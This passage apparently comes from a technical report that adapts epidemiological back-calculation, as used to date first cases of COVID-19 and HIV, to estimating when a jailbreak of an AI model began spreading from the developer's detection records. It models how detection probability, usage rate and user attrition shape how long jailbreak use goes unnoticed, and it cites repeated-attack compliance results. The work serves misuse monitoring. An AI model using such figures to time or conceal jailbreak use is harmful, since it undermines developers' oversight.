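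All of this assumes that incubation periods are lognormal. A Japanese study tested this on 86 outbreaks with known dates of infection, and 61 passed. The distribution can also vary within one disease. John Miner, who compared typhoid outbreaks in the early twentieth century, found much shorter incubation periods when the source was food rather than water, most likely because people had swallowed a different dose. Dose seems to matter less for dating an anthrax release. *Estimating the Location and Spatial Extent of a Covert Anthrax Release* reports that, with one earlier method, raising the assumed dose by orders of magnitude made little difference to the estimates.

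Even a standard incubation period can be wrong. Investigators of Legionnaires' disease, a pneumonia that people catch from contaminated water droplets, usually assume an incubation period of 2 to 10 days. *Probabilistic Analysis of a French Legionellosis Outbreak* used this range to estimate when each patient was exposed, and compared the results with the operating hours of four possible sources. But *How valid is the 2- to 10-day incubation period* (Lehfeld, Petzold and colleagues, 2023) found that only 89% of patients in a Berlin study had fallen ill by the tenth day. If that holds elsewhere, investigators who look back only ten days will miss the true exposure of about one patient in nine.

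### When each case infects the next

To date the first case of an outbreak, the analyst has to reason backwards from how fast cases grow, but chance strongly affects growth when only a handful of people are infected. In *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province*, Pekar, Worobey and colleagues (2021) repeatedly simulated the start of the COVID-19 epidemic from a single infected person. The epidemic died out in 70.3% of the simulations, usually after the first person had infected few others or none, and half of these failed epidemics were over by day 8. A minority of people cause most COVID-19 infections, so a new chain of infection can easily end before it reaches one of them.

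Only epidemics that survive are dated later, and survivors tend to have had a lucky start. *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* shows that they grow faster at first than in the long run, which the usual models of smooth growth don't capture. The simulation figures allow a rough estimate of the resulting error. If only 29.7% of epidemics survive, the survivors soon contain practically all the infections, so their average size is 3.4 times the average for all epidemics, including those that died out. At the simulations' median doubling time of 4.1 days, growing by a factor of 3.4 takes about a week. An analyst who assumes smooth growth from a single case would therefore date that case about a week too early.

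Jijón and colleagues used simulations to account for chance. Their data were 3,072 confirmed COVID-19 cases from Wuhan with symptoms starting between 10 December 2019 and 19 January 2020. Each simulation starts with one infected person. The number of people each person infects comes from a distribution with a mean of 2.5 and a very wide spread, to allow for superspreading. The time of each new infection is also random, as are whether doctors detect it (a 15% chance) and how long that takes (6.5 days on average). These figures all came from earlier studies.

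Each simulation stops on the day it reaches its 3,072nd case. The researchers set that day to 19 January, which dates every earlier event, including the first infection. They keep a simulation only if its first infection came before 10 December and its running total of cases never differed from the real total by more than 30% of 3,072. About 14% of the simulations passed, and the researchers ran more until 5,000 had passed.

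In these 5,000 simulated epidemics, the median date of the first infection was 28 November 2019, and 95% of the dates fell between 2 November and 9 December. The earliest was 26 September. By 19 January about 63,400 people had caught the virus, and doctors had detected 5.3% of them. Every infection had a 15% chance of eventually being detected, but the share was lower on that date because the epidemic was growing so fast that most of the people doctors would detect had only just caught the virus.

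The researchers tested the method on simulated epidemics with known starting dates, and the median estimate was within two or three days of the truth. Wrong estimates were more often too early than too late. Using more cases widened the range of possible dates because the 30% rule allows a gap of 922 cases. Only 169 of the real patients had symptoms by 31 December, so a simulation could have had none by then, or a thousand, and still have passed.

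They also used 406 samples to estimate that the first infection with the Alpha variant of the virus in Britain occurred on 21 August 2020 (23 July to 5 September). An updated version of their earlier model, which uses only the date of the first sample, gave nearly the same range, so the other 405 samples added very little information about when the first infection occurred.

### The first case and the common ancestor

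Pekar and colleagues also used the virus's genome as evidence. As a virus spreads, it picks up mutations at a fairly steady rate, about two a month for SARS-CoV-2, so the number of differences between two samples shows roughly how long ago they had a common ancestor. The team estimated from 583 genomes collected in China up to April 2020 that the common ancestor of all the samples existed around 9 December 2019 (17 November to 20 December). But doctors had traced one patient back to 1 December, and newspapers reported government records of a case on 17 November, so the common ancestor probably existed after the first known cases.

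The first case can predate the common ancestor of the sampled viruses because some lineages die out. Suppose Ann starts an outbreak by infecting Ben and Cara. Ben infects two people who recover without passing the virus on, and no laboratory samples any of them. Cara infects several people, and every later sample descends from those infections. The common ancestor of the samples is the virus Cara carried, so comparing their genomes cannot trace the outbreak back to Ann.

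The first case can come long before the common ancestor of the samples. The common ancestor of the pandemic HIV samples dates from the early twentieth century, but the virus had probably crossed from chimpanzees to people in Cameroon many years before. The estimated date also depends on which samples are included. *Comprehensive phylogenomic analysis of Zika virus* dates the ancestors of the outbreaks in the Americas and Singapore to late 2012. Earlier studies had dated the virus's arrival in the Americas to between October 2013 and April 2014, and the paper attributes the difference mainly to the choice of samples.

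Pekar and colleagues used their simulations to estimate the gap between the first infection and the common ancestor. In the simulated epidemics that took hold, the first infection preceded the common ancestor by a median of 8 days, though the gap could exceed 40. They then discarded every combination of ancestor date and gap in which no infected person had passed the presymptomatic stage by the date of the first known case. Which case that was is disputed. If it was the one reported for 17 November, the median gap rose to 37 days and the first infection fell around 4 November. If it was the one on 1 December, the median gap was 23 days and the first infection fell around 17 November.

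The group revised its dates a year later. By then the earliest unambiguous case was a seafood vendor whose symptoms began on 10 December, and some of the early genomes had turned out to contain sequencing errors. In *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins of SARS-CoV-2*, Pekar, Magee and colleagues (2022) also argued that the virus had passed from animals to people at least twice, producing lineages A and B. They dated the first human case of B to 18 November (23 October to 8 December) and that of A to 25 November. Other researchers have taken lineage A to be older because it matches related bat viruses at two positions in the genome, as *Evolutionary trajectory of diverse SARS-CoV-2 variants at the beginning of COVID-19 outbreak* describes. If there were two introductions, the common ancestor of all the samples lived in an animal before the first human case, rather than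 after that case as usual.

### Dating without a model of the epidemic

*Dating first cases of COVID-19* (Roberts, Rossman and Jarić, 2021) used a method from conservation science that needs no figures about the disease. Biologists use it to estimate when a species died out from the dates of its last sightings. If the last few sightings came a month apart, the species may well have survived for some months after the last one, but if they came every day until they stopped, it probably vanished soon afterwards. The paper applied the method backwards in time, replacing the last sightings with the earliest days on which a country reported cases.

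The estimate is a weighted sum of the earliest case days, up to ten of them:

θ = a₁T₁ + a₂T₂ + … + aₖTₖ

Here T₁ to Tₖ are the case days and θ is the estimated start. The weights, a₁ to aₖ, come from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. According to this theory, the earliest few records follow approximately the same family of distributions whatever the other records look like. The weights add up to 1, and some must be negative because otherwise the estimate could not fall outside the range of recorded days.

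The method dated China's first case to 17 November 2019, with a 95% bound at 4 October. Its main advantage is that it works with as few as four or five records, but a single record can then change the estimate enormously. Italy reported a case on 31 January 2020, well before the rest. A statistical test suggested that it didn't belong with the later cases, so the researchers removed it and estimated that Italy's outbreak began on 20 February, with a bound at 16 February. With that record included, the estimate moves to 1 January 2020 and the bound to 10 August 2019.

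In France, the method dated the first case to 19 January, with an early bound of 4 January, but doctors who retested old samples found an infected patient who had been in hospital on 27 December. That patient may have belonged to a chain of infection that died out, which the method isn't designed to date. If not, the bound was at least eight days too late.

### Why the dates differ

| Study | Data | Taken from other studies | First case in China | 95% range |
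|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts and colleagues | Earliest case days | Nothing about the disease | 17 November | Back to 4 October |
| Pekar and colleagues, 2021 | 583 genomes, date of first known case | Transmission model | 4 November, or 17 November if the first known case was on 1 December | Back to 15 October, or 24 October |
| Pekar and colleagues, 2022 | 787 genomes, dates of early cases | Transmission model | 18 November (lineage B) | 23 October to 8 December |
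| Jijón and colleagues | 3,072 case dates | Growth, detection probability, delay | 28 November | 2 November to 9 December |

Two of the studies give 17 November, but for different events. Roberts and colleagues used the dates of reported cases, and note that their result is the date on which the first, unreported patient would have shown symptoms. That patient would have been infected one incubation period earlier, or about five days. Both results also depend on the patient from 1 December, whom the later studies no longer count as the first. When Jijón and colleagues repeated the extinction analysis with corrected case data, both the date and its margin of error changed considerably.

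The paper's estimate is about eight days later than the 2022 estimate from genomes. The paper attributes the difference to genetic information that its method leaves out. The method treats two patients with identical viruses the same as two whose viruses differ by two mutations, although the second pair must have had more time to diverge. The paper describes its result as a "methodologically independent" confirmation of the genetic dates. The method is different, but the case dates came from the same dataset as the genetic estimate, so an error in the early cases would affect both.

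November 2019 is the most likely month based on these studies together, but there is little reason to prefer one day in it over another. The two most recent ranges are five and nearly seven weeks wide, even though the epidemic had thousands of recorded cases, hundreds of genomes, and investigators who went back through hospital records to find the earliest patients.

### What a dating method needs

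Back-calculation always requires the distribution of the delay from infection to detection. For a common-source outbreak, the analyst needs little else. For a spreading outbreak, the analyst also needs to know how fast infections grew before anyone was counting them. Estimates of growth are often poor, even for famous epidemics. *Quantifying the transmission potential of pandemic influenza* (Chowell and Nishiura, 2007) lists estimates for the 1918 influenza that range from 1.5 to 5.4 new infections per patient, depending on the place, wave, data and method. For the Alpha variant, the earlier model used a figure of 1.5 and put the first infection in early August 2020. Updating the figure to 1.9 and allowing for superspreading moved the date to later that month.

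The detection probability matters about as much as growth, because a lower probability means more unseen infections for the same number of detected cases, and those infections took time to build up. It was 15% in the Wuhan model and 1% in the British one, where a case counted only if a laboratory had sequenced the sample. Jijón and colleagues warn that this probability is hard to estimate early in an outbreak and can change quickly once a public alert leads to more testing. Their model holds it constant, so they could use only data from the weeks before the alert.

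The last requirement is an earliest possible date. Without one, a method may return implausible dates, such as the Italian bound of August 2019, which is almost two months before the earliest bound for China. A developer has a firm earliest date for jailbreaks of its own model, because outsiders cannot have used one before the company gave them access.

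## What could play the part of the incubation period

For a jailbreak, the developer has detection dates but no incubation period, so some other delay has to take its place in the convolution equation. It could be the delay from a single use to the detection of that use, or from an account's first use to the detection of that account. It could also be the delay from the jailbreak's first use to the developer's discovery of it, or from private sharing to a public post.

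### What the delay has to do

The incubation period in the HIV work had four properties that made back-calculation possible. It had a definite start, because a person catches HIV on a particular day even if nobody knows which. It applied to many people, so an analyst could predict how many of those infected in one year would fall ill in another. The analyst knew its distribution from a source other than the diagnosis counts, which can't show whether the distribution is right. And the distribution either stayed the same over the years or changed in a way the analyst could describe.

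The last condition was a problem even for HIV. Sun and colleagues report that antiretroviral drugs lengthened the incubation period in the 1990s, so statisticians had to extend their methods. In England and Wales, the average time from infection to diagnosis fell between 2001 and 2010 because more people took HIV tests.

Suppose thirty accounts first use a jailbreak on 30 May, and the developer, which has just improved its monitoring, detects them all the next day. An analyst who still uses last year's average delay of 20 days between first use and detection will date those first uses to 11 May, 19 days too early.

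### From a single use to its detection

The delay between a request that uses the jailbreak and when it is flagged has a clear start, because every request has a timestamp. A jailbreak may be used thousands of times, so there may be many such delays to measure. But blocked requests have no delay, so only the uses that staff or programs flag later are useful for the estimate.

Many of the longer delays arise because staff find past uses all at once, when they recognise a jailbreak and search the logs. Suppose they do this on 1 June and find 30 uses from May. A use on 3 May then has a delay of 29 days and a use on 31 May has a delay of one day. These delays measure only how long before the search each use took place, so they are no guide to how long the next jailbreak's uses will go unnoticed.

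Security researchers have the same problem with software vulnerabilities. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, compiled timelines for 3,758 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. For 2,401 of them, the earliest evidence of exploitation was a catalogue listing. Catalogues often add entries in batches, and the one run by the American agency CISA listed 287 on its first day. In total, 1,041 of the exploitation dates coincided with a batch listing or import. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy excluded these dates when calculating intervals because exploitation had begun earlier, often by years. A developer could take the same precaution by recording whether routine monitoring or a later search found each use of a jailbreak.

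### From the jailbreak's first use to its discovery

The time between a jailbreak's first use and its discovery can't serve as the incubation period, because it is what the developer is trying to find out. If the developer knew it, subtracting it from the date of discovery would already give the date of first use. Each jailbreak also has only one first use and one discovery, so it supplies a single value rather than a distribution.

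The developer could borrow values from earlier cases. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who searched data from 11 million computers and found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. The attacks had gone on for 312 days on average, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. If jailbreaks went undiscovered for as long, one discovered on 1 June would have started around 24 July of the previous year on average. The start would be 13 May in the shortest case and the beginning of December two and a half years earlier in the longest.

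Such a range may be better than nothing, but it isn't back-calculation, because it uses only the date of discovery and ignores the other 40 detections in the invented case from the start of this report. The borrowed values are also likely to be too short. As Bonhomme and Dulaunoy point out, a recorded date of exploitation is only the latest date on which the exploitation could have begun. Cases that nobody discovered also supply no values.

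### From private sharing to a public post

This lag begins when somebody shares the jailbreak in a private group and ends when somebody posts it publicly. A developer may recognise the jailbreak on the day of the public post or a month later, so the analyst would have to add a second delay, from the post to detection. Each jailbreak again supplies one value for any given pair of platforms, but researchers who watch both platforms can collect values from many jailbreaks, as *Do Anything Now* did.

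The lag has a narrower use when the developer first learns of a jailbreak from a public post, because typical lags suggest how long people may already have had it. It can't be used for jailbreaks that nobody posts.

### From an account's first use to its detection

An account is the closest counterpart to a patient. The developer may detect it at any time from its first use of the jailbreak to its last. A jailbreak can involve hundreds of accounts. If the developer has complete logs for some past jailbreaks, it can in principle measure the delay from first use to detection in those cases and apply the result to a jailbreak whose early logs have expired.

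| Delay | Clear start? | Many values per jailbreak? | Can it come from other cases? | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single use to detection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, a search produces many delays at once |
| Account's first use to detection | Yes | Yes | Yes, if complete logs exist | Only while monitoring and users stay the same |
| Jailbreak's first use to discovery | Yes | No, only one | Rarely | Unknown |
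| Private sharing to public post | Only to group members | No, one per pair of platforms | Yes, on platforms that researchers watch | Unknown |

Epidemiologists have already used a delay that depends on behaviour rather than biology. Hardly anyone records a person's first use of heroin, but clinics record the first treatment. Nordt, Landolt and Stohler (2009), in *Estimating incidence trends in regular heroin use in 26 regions of Switzerland*, estimated the delay between the two from registers in 11 Swiss cantons. Among users who entered treatment within ten years, half did so within two. The researchers used this distribution to allow for users who had not yet entered treatment, and estimated that new heroin use in those cantons peaked in 1990 at 2,572 people. They had an advantage over a developer whose logs have expired, because many patients had told the clinics when they started using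 heroin.

The best objection to the account-level delay is that accounts are not detected independently. One man's AIDS diagnosis doesn't make another man fall ill, but once staff recognise a jailbreak in one account, they can search for it in all the others. A new jailbreak may go unnoticed in every account until staff first recognise it, and within hours the developer may find every account that has used it. In that case, each account's delay is the time from its first use of the jailbreak to the day of discovery, and the developer faces the circular delay again.

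Sánchez-Niubò, Aalen and colleagues (2013) faced a similar problem in *A multi-state model to estimate incidence of heroin use*, because for years Spain had almost no treatment for heroin users to enter. They let the chance of starting treatment depend on the calendar year and not on how long a person had used heroin. They assumed a chance of 1% a year up to 1981 and a steady rise after that. Their data gave 8% for 1991 and 29% for 2005. They estimated that new heroin use peaked between 1985 and 1990. An earlier study of the same treatment database assumed that treatment was equally available throughout and put the peak around 1980. Sánchez-Niubò and colleagues blame that assumption for the early date.

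A developer could likewise use one detection rate for the period before it recognised the jailbreak and a higher one for the period after. To estimate the earlier rate, it needs accounts that routine monitoring caught before anyone knew what to search for. It will have some if its monitoring looks for harmful answers, whatever wording produced them. If only a search for the exploit can find the accounts, the developer can't estimate the earlier rate, and the objection still applies.

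### Where the comparison with incubation breaks down

An account stays undetected until the developer makes some effort to find it, whereas AIDS develops whether or not anyone is looking for it. Back-calculation can still be used, because it also works with HIV tests, which people have to decide to take. In *A New Method for Estimating the Number of Undiagnosed HIV Infected*, Fellows, Morris and colleagues (2015) estimated the delay from infection to diagnosis among men who have sex with men in the Seattle area. They used the date of each man's last negative test, since he must have caught the virus between that test and his diagnosis. The median delay was half a year if infections were spread evenly over these gaps, and 1.3 years if every man had caught the virus the day after his negative test.

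The gaps averaged 2.8 years for white men and 4.3 years for African American men, so a single distribution would have been wrong for both. Analysts can also estimate the delay along with the number of infections, as the Dutch model did. *Estimates of the HIV undiagnosed population in Belgium* does this for people diagnosed after the earliest stage but before AIDS, whose delay depends on how many people take routine tests and when symptoms begin. Analysts can therefore use a delay that depends on effort, but they have to measure it in the right population and keep it up to date.

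Concealment is harder to deal with. A person with HIV can delay a test but not the onset of illness, whereas someone using a jailbreak may try to avoid detection and may become more careful after seeing others lose their accounts. Drugs also lengthened the incubation period of AIDS, but doctors knew when the drugs had arrived and who was taking them. A developer has no such record of who is hiding, and it can't measure the delay for users it never detects.

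The most basic difference is that detection may never happen. Fellows and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that 95% of people with HIV develop AIDS within 18 years, so the early analysts could assume that nearly every infection would eventually appear in the counts. That assumption did not hold for COVID-19, because many infected people never took a test. Jahja and colleagues therefore set out to estimate only the infections that would later appear in case reports. They argued that estimating the rest generally requires assumptions that are hard to substantiate.

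For jailbreaks, the convolution equation needs an extra term:

y(t) = p · Σ x(s) · f(t − s), summed over all periods s up to t

Here x(s) is the number of uses in period s, and p is the probability that the developer ever detects a given use. The delay distribution, f, now describes only the uses the developer detects. As with the doubled epidemic in the HIV example, halving p and doubling the number of uses leaves the expected number of detections unchanged.

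The analyst has to keep p and f separate. Suppose a developer tests its monitoring over 30 days and counts every missed use as a delay of 31 days. A monitor that catches half of all uses after one day and misses the rest then has an average delay of 16 days, the same as a monitor that catches every use after 16 days. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) avoids this confusion by reporting the detection rate separately from the delay among detected cases.

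The probability can also change over time. Goldwasser studies the general problem, in which the chance that one event leads to another depends on the date of the first event. For example, the share of COVID-19 cases that end in death was 3.6% for the original virus and 0.7% for the Omicron variant, according to one estimate cited there. A new classifier could suddenly change a developer's p by as much.

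### How long an account goes undetected

A simple model shows what the account-level delay depends on. Suppose the developer detects each use with probability p, independently of all the others, and an account makes u uses a day. On average it takes 1/p uses to produce one detection, just as it takes six throws of a die on average to get a six. At u uses a day, the mean delay is therefore about

1/(pu) days

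If p, the chance of detecting each use of the jailbreak, is 0.01, an account that uses it once a day goes undetected for 100 days on average. At 20 uses a day, the average falls to 5 days. These figures are illustrative, not measurements from any developer.

Individual accounts vary widely around these averages. The chance that an account is still undetected after t days is (1 − p)^(ut). The developer detects 7% of the once-a-day accounts within a week and half of them within about 69 days. The standard deviation of the delay is about as large as its mean, so an account's detection date is weak evidence of when the account started.

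Computer scientists have used almost the same model to date infections by internet worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. An infected computer contacts random addresses to find new victims. *Network Telescopes* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2004) describes how researchers watch a range of addresses that has little or no legitimate traffic. An infected computer eventually contacts one of them. Wang, Chen and Chen (2010), in *Darknet-Based Inference of Internet Worm Temporal Characteristics*, showed that the average wait for this first contact is one divided by the chance of a contact in each unit of time. They worked out each computer's average wait from the gaps between its later contacts, then subtracted that wait from the time of its first contact to estimate when it was infected.

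In one simulation, the first computer was infected at time 0 but made no contact until time 115. The second was infected at time 85 and made contact at time 99, so it appeared to have been infected first. The corrected estimates of the infection times were 20 and 74, which restored the right order.

The method is less suited to jailbreaks. It assumes that an infected computer contacts new addresses at a constant rate, which is reasonable for a program but not for a person. It also needs several contacts from each computer, whereas a developer that suspends an account at the first detection will observe only one jailbreak attempt from that account.

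A slow start causes errors even for worms. Wang and colleagues simulated an attacker who makes the first computer contact far fewer addresses than the other infected computers do. Their method still identified the first computer about 80% of the time, compared with 70% when they took the earliest contact. If the inventor of a jailbreak tried it only now and then, its first use would be hard to date for the same reason, even if the inventor wasn't trying to hide.

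People also stop using a jailbreak, which both lowers the chance of detection and shortens the delays that the developer observes. Suppose each user has the same chance of giving up every day, and lasts 30 days on average. With p still at 0.01, the model gives these results:

| | One use a day | 20 uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| Mean delay if users never stop | 100 days | 5 days |
| Share of accounts ever detected if users stop | 23% | 86% |
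| Mean delay among those detected if users stop | 23 days | 4 days |

Monitoring that would take 100 days on average to catch someone who kept using the jailbreak once a day can still show a mean delay of only 23 days. Most users who would have been caught late stop before they are detected, so their long delays are never recorded. A developer that measures the 23-day delay may wrongly conclude that its monitoring is fairly quick.

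To apply the amended equation to accounts, the analyst has to let x(s) be the number of accounts that start in period s, and replace p with the share of accounts that the developer ever detects. In this example, that share is 23% or 86%, even though the chance of detecting any one use is 1%.

The heroin studies make a similar correction for people who die or give up the drug before entering treatment. Nordt and colleagues assume that 4% of users do so each year. If 44 people who began using heroin in a given year enter treatment 20 years later, the researchers infer that 100 people began that year, because 0.96 to the power of 20 is about 0.44.

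Some jailbreak research also measures waiting times, but it counts attempts until a jailbreak works, not days until the developer notices. *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) tested three small models on 60 harmful prompts, repeating each prompt until the model complied, up to ten times. Phi-3 Mini complied with 52% of the prompts, Llama 3.2 with 10% and Qwen 3 with 7%. These results can't supply f, because a model may comply on the second attempt without its developer finding out. They have some bearing on u, since a person who has to repeat a request gives the developer more chances to detect it.

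The distribution of delays for a whole jailbreak depends on its mix of light and heavy users. If nine in ten new accounts use it once a day and the rest use it 20 times a day, the mean delay is 90.5 days, assuming that nobody stops. If the proportions are reversed, the mean is 14.5 days, even though the developer's monitoring is the same. The mean delay would lengthen as a jailbreak spread from enthusiasts to casual users. An analyst who kept using the shorter delay would date the later users' first uses 76 days too late on average.

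Early detections overstate the share of heavy users in this mix. Suppose 90 once-a-day accounts and 10 heavy ones all start on the same day. After a week, the developer can expect to have detected about six of the 90 and seven or eight of the 10. Heavy users then make up more than half of the detected accounts, although they are a tenth of the total. The equation can allow for a changing mix by using a different f for each starting period, but the developer would have to know how often undetected accounts use the jailbreak.

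## What detection dates reveal about the start

The start of a jailbreak's spread is easiest to date when there is no detection delay, meaning that the developer detects each use as it happens or not at all. How long the jailbreak goes unnoticed then depends only on the detection probability, p, and the number of uses.

### From the start to the first detection

Suppose a jailbreak begins with λ uses a day and its use grows at rate r, so that after t days people use it λe^(rt) times a day. The total number of uses by then is

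λ(e^(rt) − 1) / r

On average the developer detects a fraction p of them. If the uses occur independently and the developer has the same chance of detecting each one, the number of detections follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of a zero in a Poisson distribution is e raised to minus the expected number, so

P(no detection by day t) = exp(−pλ(e^(rt) − 1) / r)

Setting this to one half and solving for t gives the median lag between the start and the first detection:

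median lag = ln(1 + r ln 2 / (pλ)) / r

*Infectious Disease Horizon in Emerging Infectious Diseases* derives a more general version for epidemics. It replaces the constant p with the probability that doctors have detected an infection within a given number of days of its start, which also accounts for delays.

Suppose λ is one use a day and the doubling time is seven days, which makes r about 0.099. The median lag is about 43 days if the developer detects one use in a thousand (p = 0.001), and about 21 days if it detects one in a hundred. The actual lag may be far from the median. When p is 0.001, there is a 5% chance that the first detection comes within 18 days and a 5% chance that it takes more than about 58.

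The formula assumes smooth growth, although chance strongly affects growth while there are few uses. This matters less than one might expect, because in the simulations of *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics*, most of the variation in the time to first detection came from which infection a laboratory happened to sample and how long the sampling took. However, the study's smooth-growth approximation underestimated the longest delays before detection, because some epidemics stay small for a long time before they grow quickly.

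The formula also defines the "start" as the day when use reached λ a day and began to grow steadily. *The Novel Coronavirus, 2019-nCoV, is Highly Contagious* (Sanche, Lin and colleagues, 2020) estimated the equivalent date for COVID-19 in Wuhan, but cautioned that the first infection probably came earlier, since several infections may be needed before exponential growth sets in. For a jailbreak, the date is likewise closer to the start of circulation than to first use. If the inventor had tried the jailbreak occasionally for a month beforehand, the estimate would not reflect that use.

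### Counting back to a date

The formula gives the probability of a lag for a known start date, but the analyst needs the probability of a start date for a known detection date. The two distributions match only if all start dates were equally likely before the analyst took the detection into account. Under that assumption, if the first detection came on 1 June and the median lag is 43 days, there is an even chance that the jailbreak started before 19 April.

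According to Jijón and colleagues, epidemiologists typically use a uniform prior, which gives every possible starting date the same weight. They did this themselves when they checked their results for Wuhan with a more standard method, simulating 10,000 epidemics for each starting date from 2 September to 10 December 2019.

The assumption that all start dates are equally likely is doubtful for jailbreaks, because people may well try hardest to break a model when it is new. Suppose the developer released the model 35 days before the first detection and p is 0.01. Under that assumption, there is an 18% chance that the jailbreak started in the week after release. If the analyst has reason to think a start in that week was five times as likely as in any other week, the chance rises to 53%.

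### The cost of an error in p

The detection probability is the input a developer is least likely to know. When λ is one use a day, this probability affects the median lag as follows.

| p | Seven-day doubling time | Sixty-day doubling time | No growth | Average uses up to the first detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 days | 7 days | 7 days | 10 |
| 0.01 | 21 days | 51 days | 69 days | 100 |
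| 0.001 | 43 days | 190 days | 693 days | 1,000 |

If p is ten times smaller, people have to use the jailbreak about ten times as often before the developer detects it. When use is growing exponentially, a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or 23 days at a seven-day doubling time, so a tenfold error in p shifts the estimated start date by at most 23 days. The shift is smaller when detection comes early, because total use starts from zero and at first grows proportionally faster than daily use. For example, lowering p from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the estimated start only about 16 days earlier.

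The same error shifts the estimated start by many more days when growth is slow. With a sixty-day doubling time, lowering the detection rate from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 139 days to the lag, and with no growth it multiplies the lag by ten. A jailbreak that spreads fast is therefore easier to date than one that a steady group of people uses for months.

Sanche and colleagues' estimates for Wuhan follow this rule closely. From the dates on which the first infected travellers from the city reached 26 other provinces, they estimated that exponential growth began on 20 December 2019 if the provinces detected every infected traveller. With a detection probability of 50% the date became 18 December, and with 10% it became 12 December. The estimated growth rate was 0.29 a day in all three cases, a doubling time of 2.4 days. Under the rule, 50% detection moves the start back by one doubling, or 2.4 days,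 and 10% detection moves it back by 3.3 doublings, or about 8 days, close to the estimated shifts of 2 and 8 days.

An error in λ has the same effect on the estimated date as an equal proportional error in p, because the formula contains only their product. A developer that assumes the jailbreak started at one use a day, when it started at one use every ten days, will date the start up to 3.3 doubling times too late.

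The number of uses up to the first detection averages 1/p, where p is the chance of detecting any one use. The growth rate doesn't change this average, because it affects only how soon those uses happen. So a developer that only wants to know how much misuse it missed doesn't need to date the jailbreak first. But if its estimate of p is ten times too high, its estimate of the number of uses will be ten times too low. The actual number also varies widely by chance. With p at 0.001, there is a 5% chance that the first detection comes within about 50 uses and a 5% chance that it takes more than about 3,000.

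A delay in detection increases the number of infections that have occurred by the time the first is detected. For the Alpha variant in Britain, *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* assumed that laboratories sampled and sequenced about 1% of infections, so it took 95 infections on average to produce the first one that would be sequenced. Sampling came a week after infection on average, and the number of infections grew 1.7-fold in that time, to about 160. The mean in the simulations was 159, with a standard deviation of 158.

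### Checking the answer against the release date

The lag can't be longer than the time between the model's release and the first detection. Suppose the developer released its model 30 days before the first detection. With p at 0.001, λ at one use a day and a seven-day doubling time, people would have used the jailbreak about 187 times in those 30 days even if it started on the day of release. The chance of at least one detection by then is only 17%.

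One possible response is to rule out start dates before the release. The median lag then falls from 43 days to 23, which places half the remaining probability in the first week after release. Most of that concentration comes from cutting off the distribution at 30 days, not from evidence about the jailbreak. The inputs gave only a 17% chance of detection within 30 days, which is better treated as a reason to doubt them. If p were 0.01, or if the jailbreak had started at ten uses a day, that chance would have been 85%. With p still at 0.001 but a doubling time of four days, it would have been 65%. The original inputs may still be right, since events with a 17% chance happen often.

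Epidemiologists can use the same reasoning to estimate growth. *What Can We Learn from the Travelers Data in Detecting Disease Outbreaks* (2020) calculates how many infected travellers must have left a city by a given day to conclude that the local epidemic's growth rate exceeds 0.1 per day. The number depends on whether the date of the first local infection is known. In the extreme case, a traveller carrying the disease abroad on the first day of the epidemic is strong evidence that it is spreading fast at home.

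A release date is less informative than a known first infection, because the jailbreak may have started long after the release. The release date can show that the inputs imply too long a lag, but not too short a one. If the developer released the model a year before the detection, the date is useless as a check.

### Using the whole series

So far the growth rate has been an assumption, but the developer can estimate it from a series of detections if detections grow at the same rate as uses. The two rates match even when detections are delayed, as long as growth is steady and the distribution of delays stays the same.

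Suppose people use a jailbreak 100, 200, 400 and 800 times in four successive weeks. For simplicity, suppose also that the developer detects every use, half in the same week and half in the next. It then detects 50, 150, 300 and 600 uses in those weeks. From the second week on, detections double every week, just as uses do, and equal three quarters of that week's uses.

The convolution equation gives the same result for any fixed distribution of delays. If uses have been growing steadily for some time, then

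y(t) = p · λe^(rt) · Σ e^(−ra) f(a), summed over all delays a

The sum doesn't depend on t, so the delay scales the curve of detections down without changing its growth rate, r. On an exponential growth curve, scaling down looks the same as shifting later. If the delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of m days, the shift is ln(1 + rm) / r days.

| Mean delay | Shift at a seven-day doubling time | Shift at a sixty-day doubling time |
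|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 7 days | 9 days |
| 40 days | 16 days | 33 days |

A developer that believes the mean delay from use to detection is 10 days when it is really 40 will date the start about 9 days too late if use doubles every 7 days, and about 23 days too late if it doubles every 60 days. The error is smaller than the 30-day difference between the two means because most uses of a growing jailbreak are recent. With a 7-day doubling time and a mean delay of 40 days, the uses the developer detects on any one day are 8 days old on average.

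A change in the delay distorts apparent growth. Sanche and colleagues found that the time from symptoms to hospital admission in China fell from 5.5 days to 1.5 after 18 January 2020, as people became aware of the risk. At their estimated growth rate, the number of people developing symptoms each day rose about 3.2-fold in four days, so the shorter delay alone could have tripled daily admissions. A change in growth can also bias estimates. Goldwasser notes that many widely used methods ignore the delay between infection and report, and that the resulting bias is greatest around interventions, when growth is changing.

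More detections narrow down the growth rate, but they don't determine p or λ. Suppose the developer detects ten uses in one week, and detections have been doubling every seven days. If p is 0.01, there were about 1,000 uses that week, and counting back to one use a day puts the start about 46 days before the week began. If p is 0.001, there were about 10,000 uses, and the start was about 70 days before the week began, which is again 3.3 doublings earlier.

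The earliest detections also still have some influence on the estimated start date. Jijón and colleagues reran their Wuhan analysis on an outdated dataset of 202 cases, in which the first case was dated 2 December instead of 10 December. The estimated start was about a week earlier. They call the effect relatively limited, but it is nearly as large as the eight-day shift in the date of the first case.

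The absence of early detections is also evidence. In the invented case from the start of this report, the developer first detected the jailbreak on 1 June and detected 40 more uses in the next two weeks. If use had been doubling every seven days, with a constant p and no delays, the developer should have expected about 13 detections before 1 June. The chance of having none would be roughly one in 600,000. Use would have to double about every three days to make the lack of earlier detections plausible. More likely, p jumped once the staff knew what to look for, in which case the 40 later detections can't be combined with the first one to estimate growth.

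### More use or better detection

A gradual change in p is harder to notice. Suppose the developer detects 10, 20 and 40 uses in three successive weeks. At least two histories fit these counts exactly.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections | 10 | 20 | 40 |
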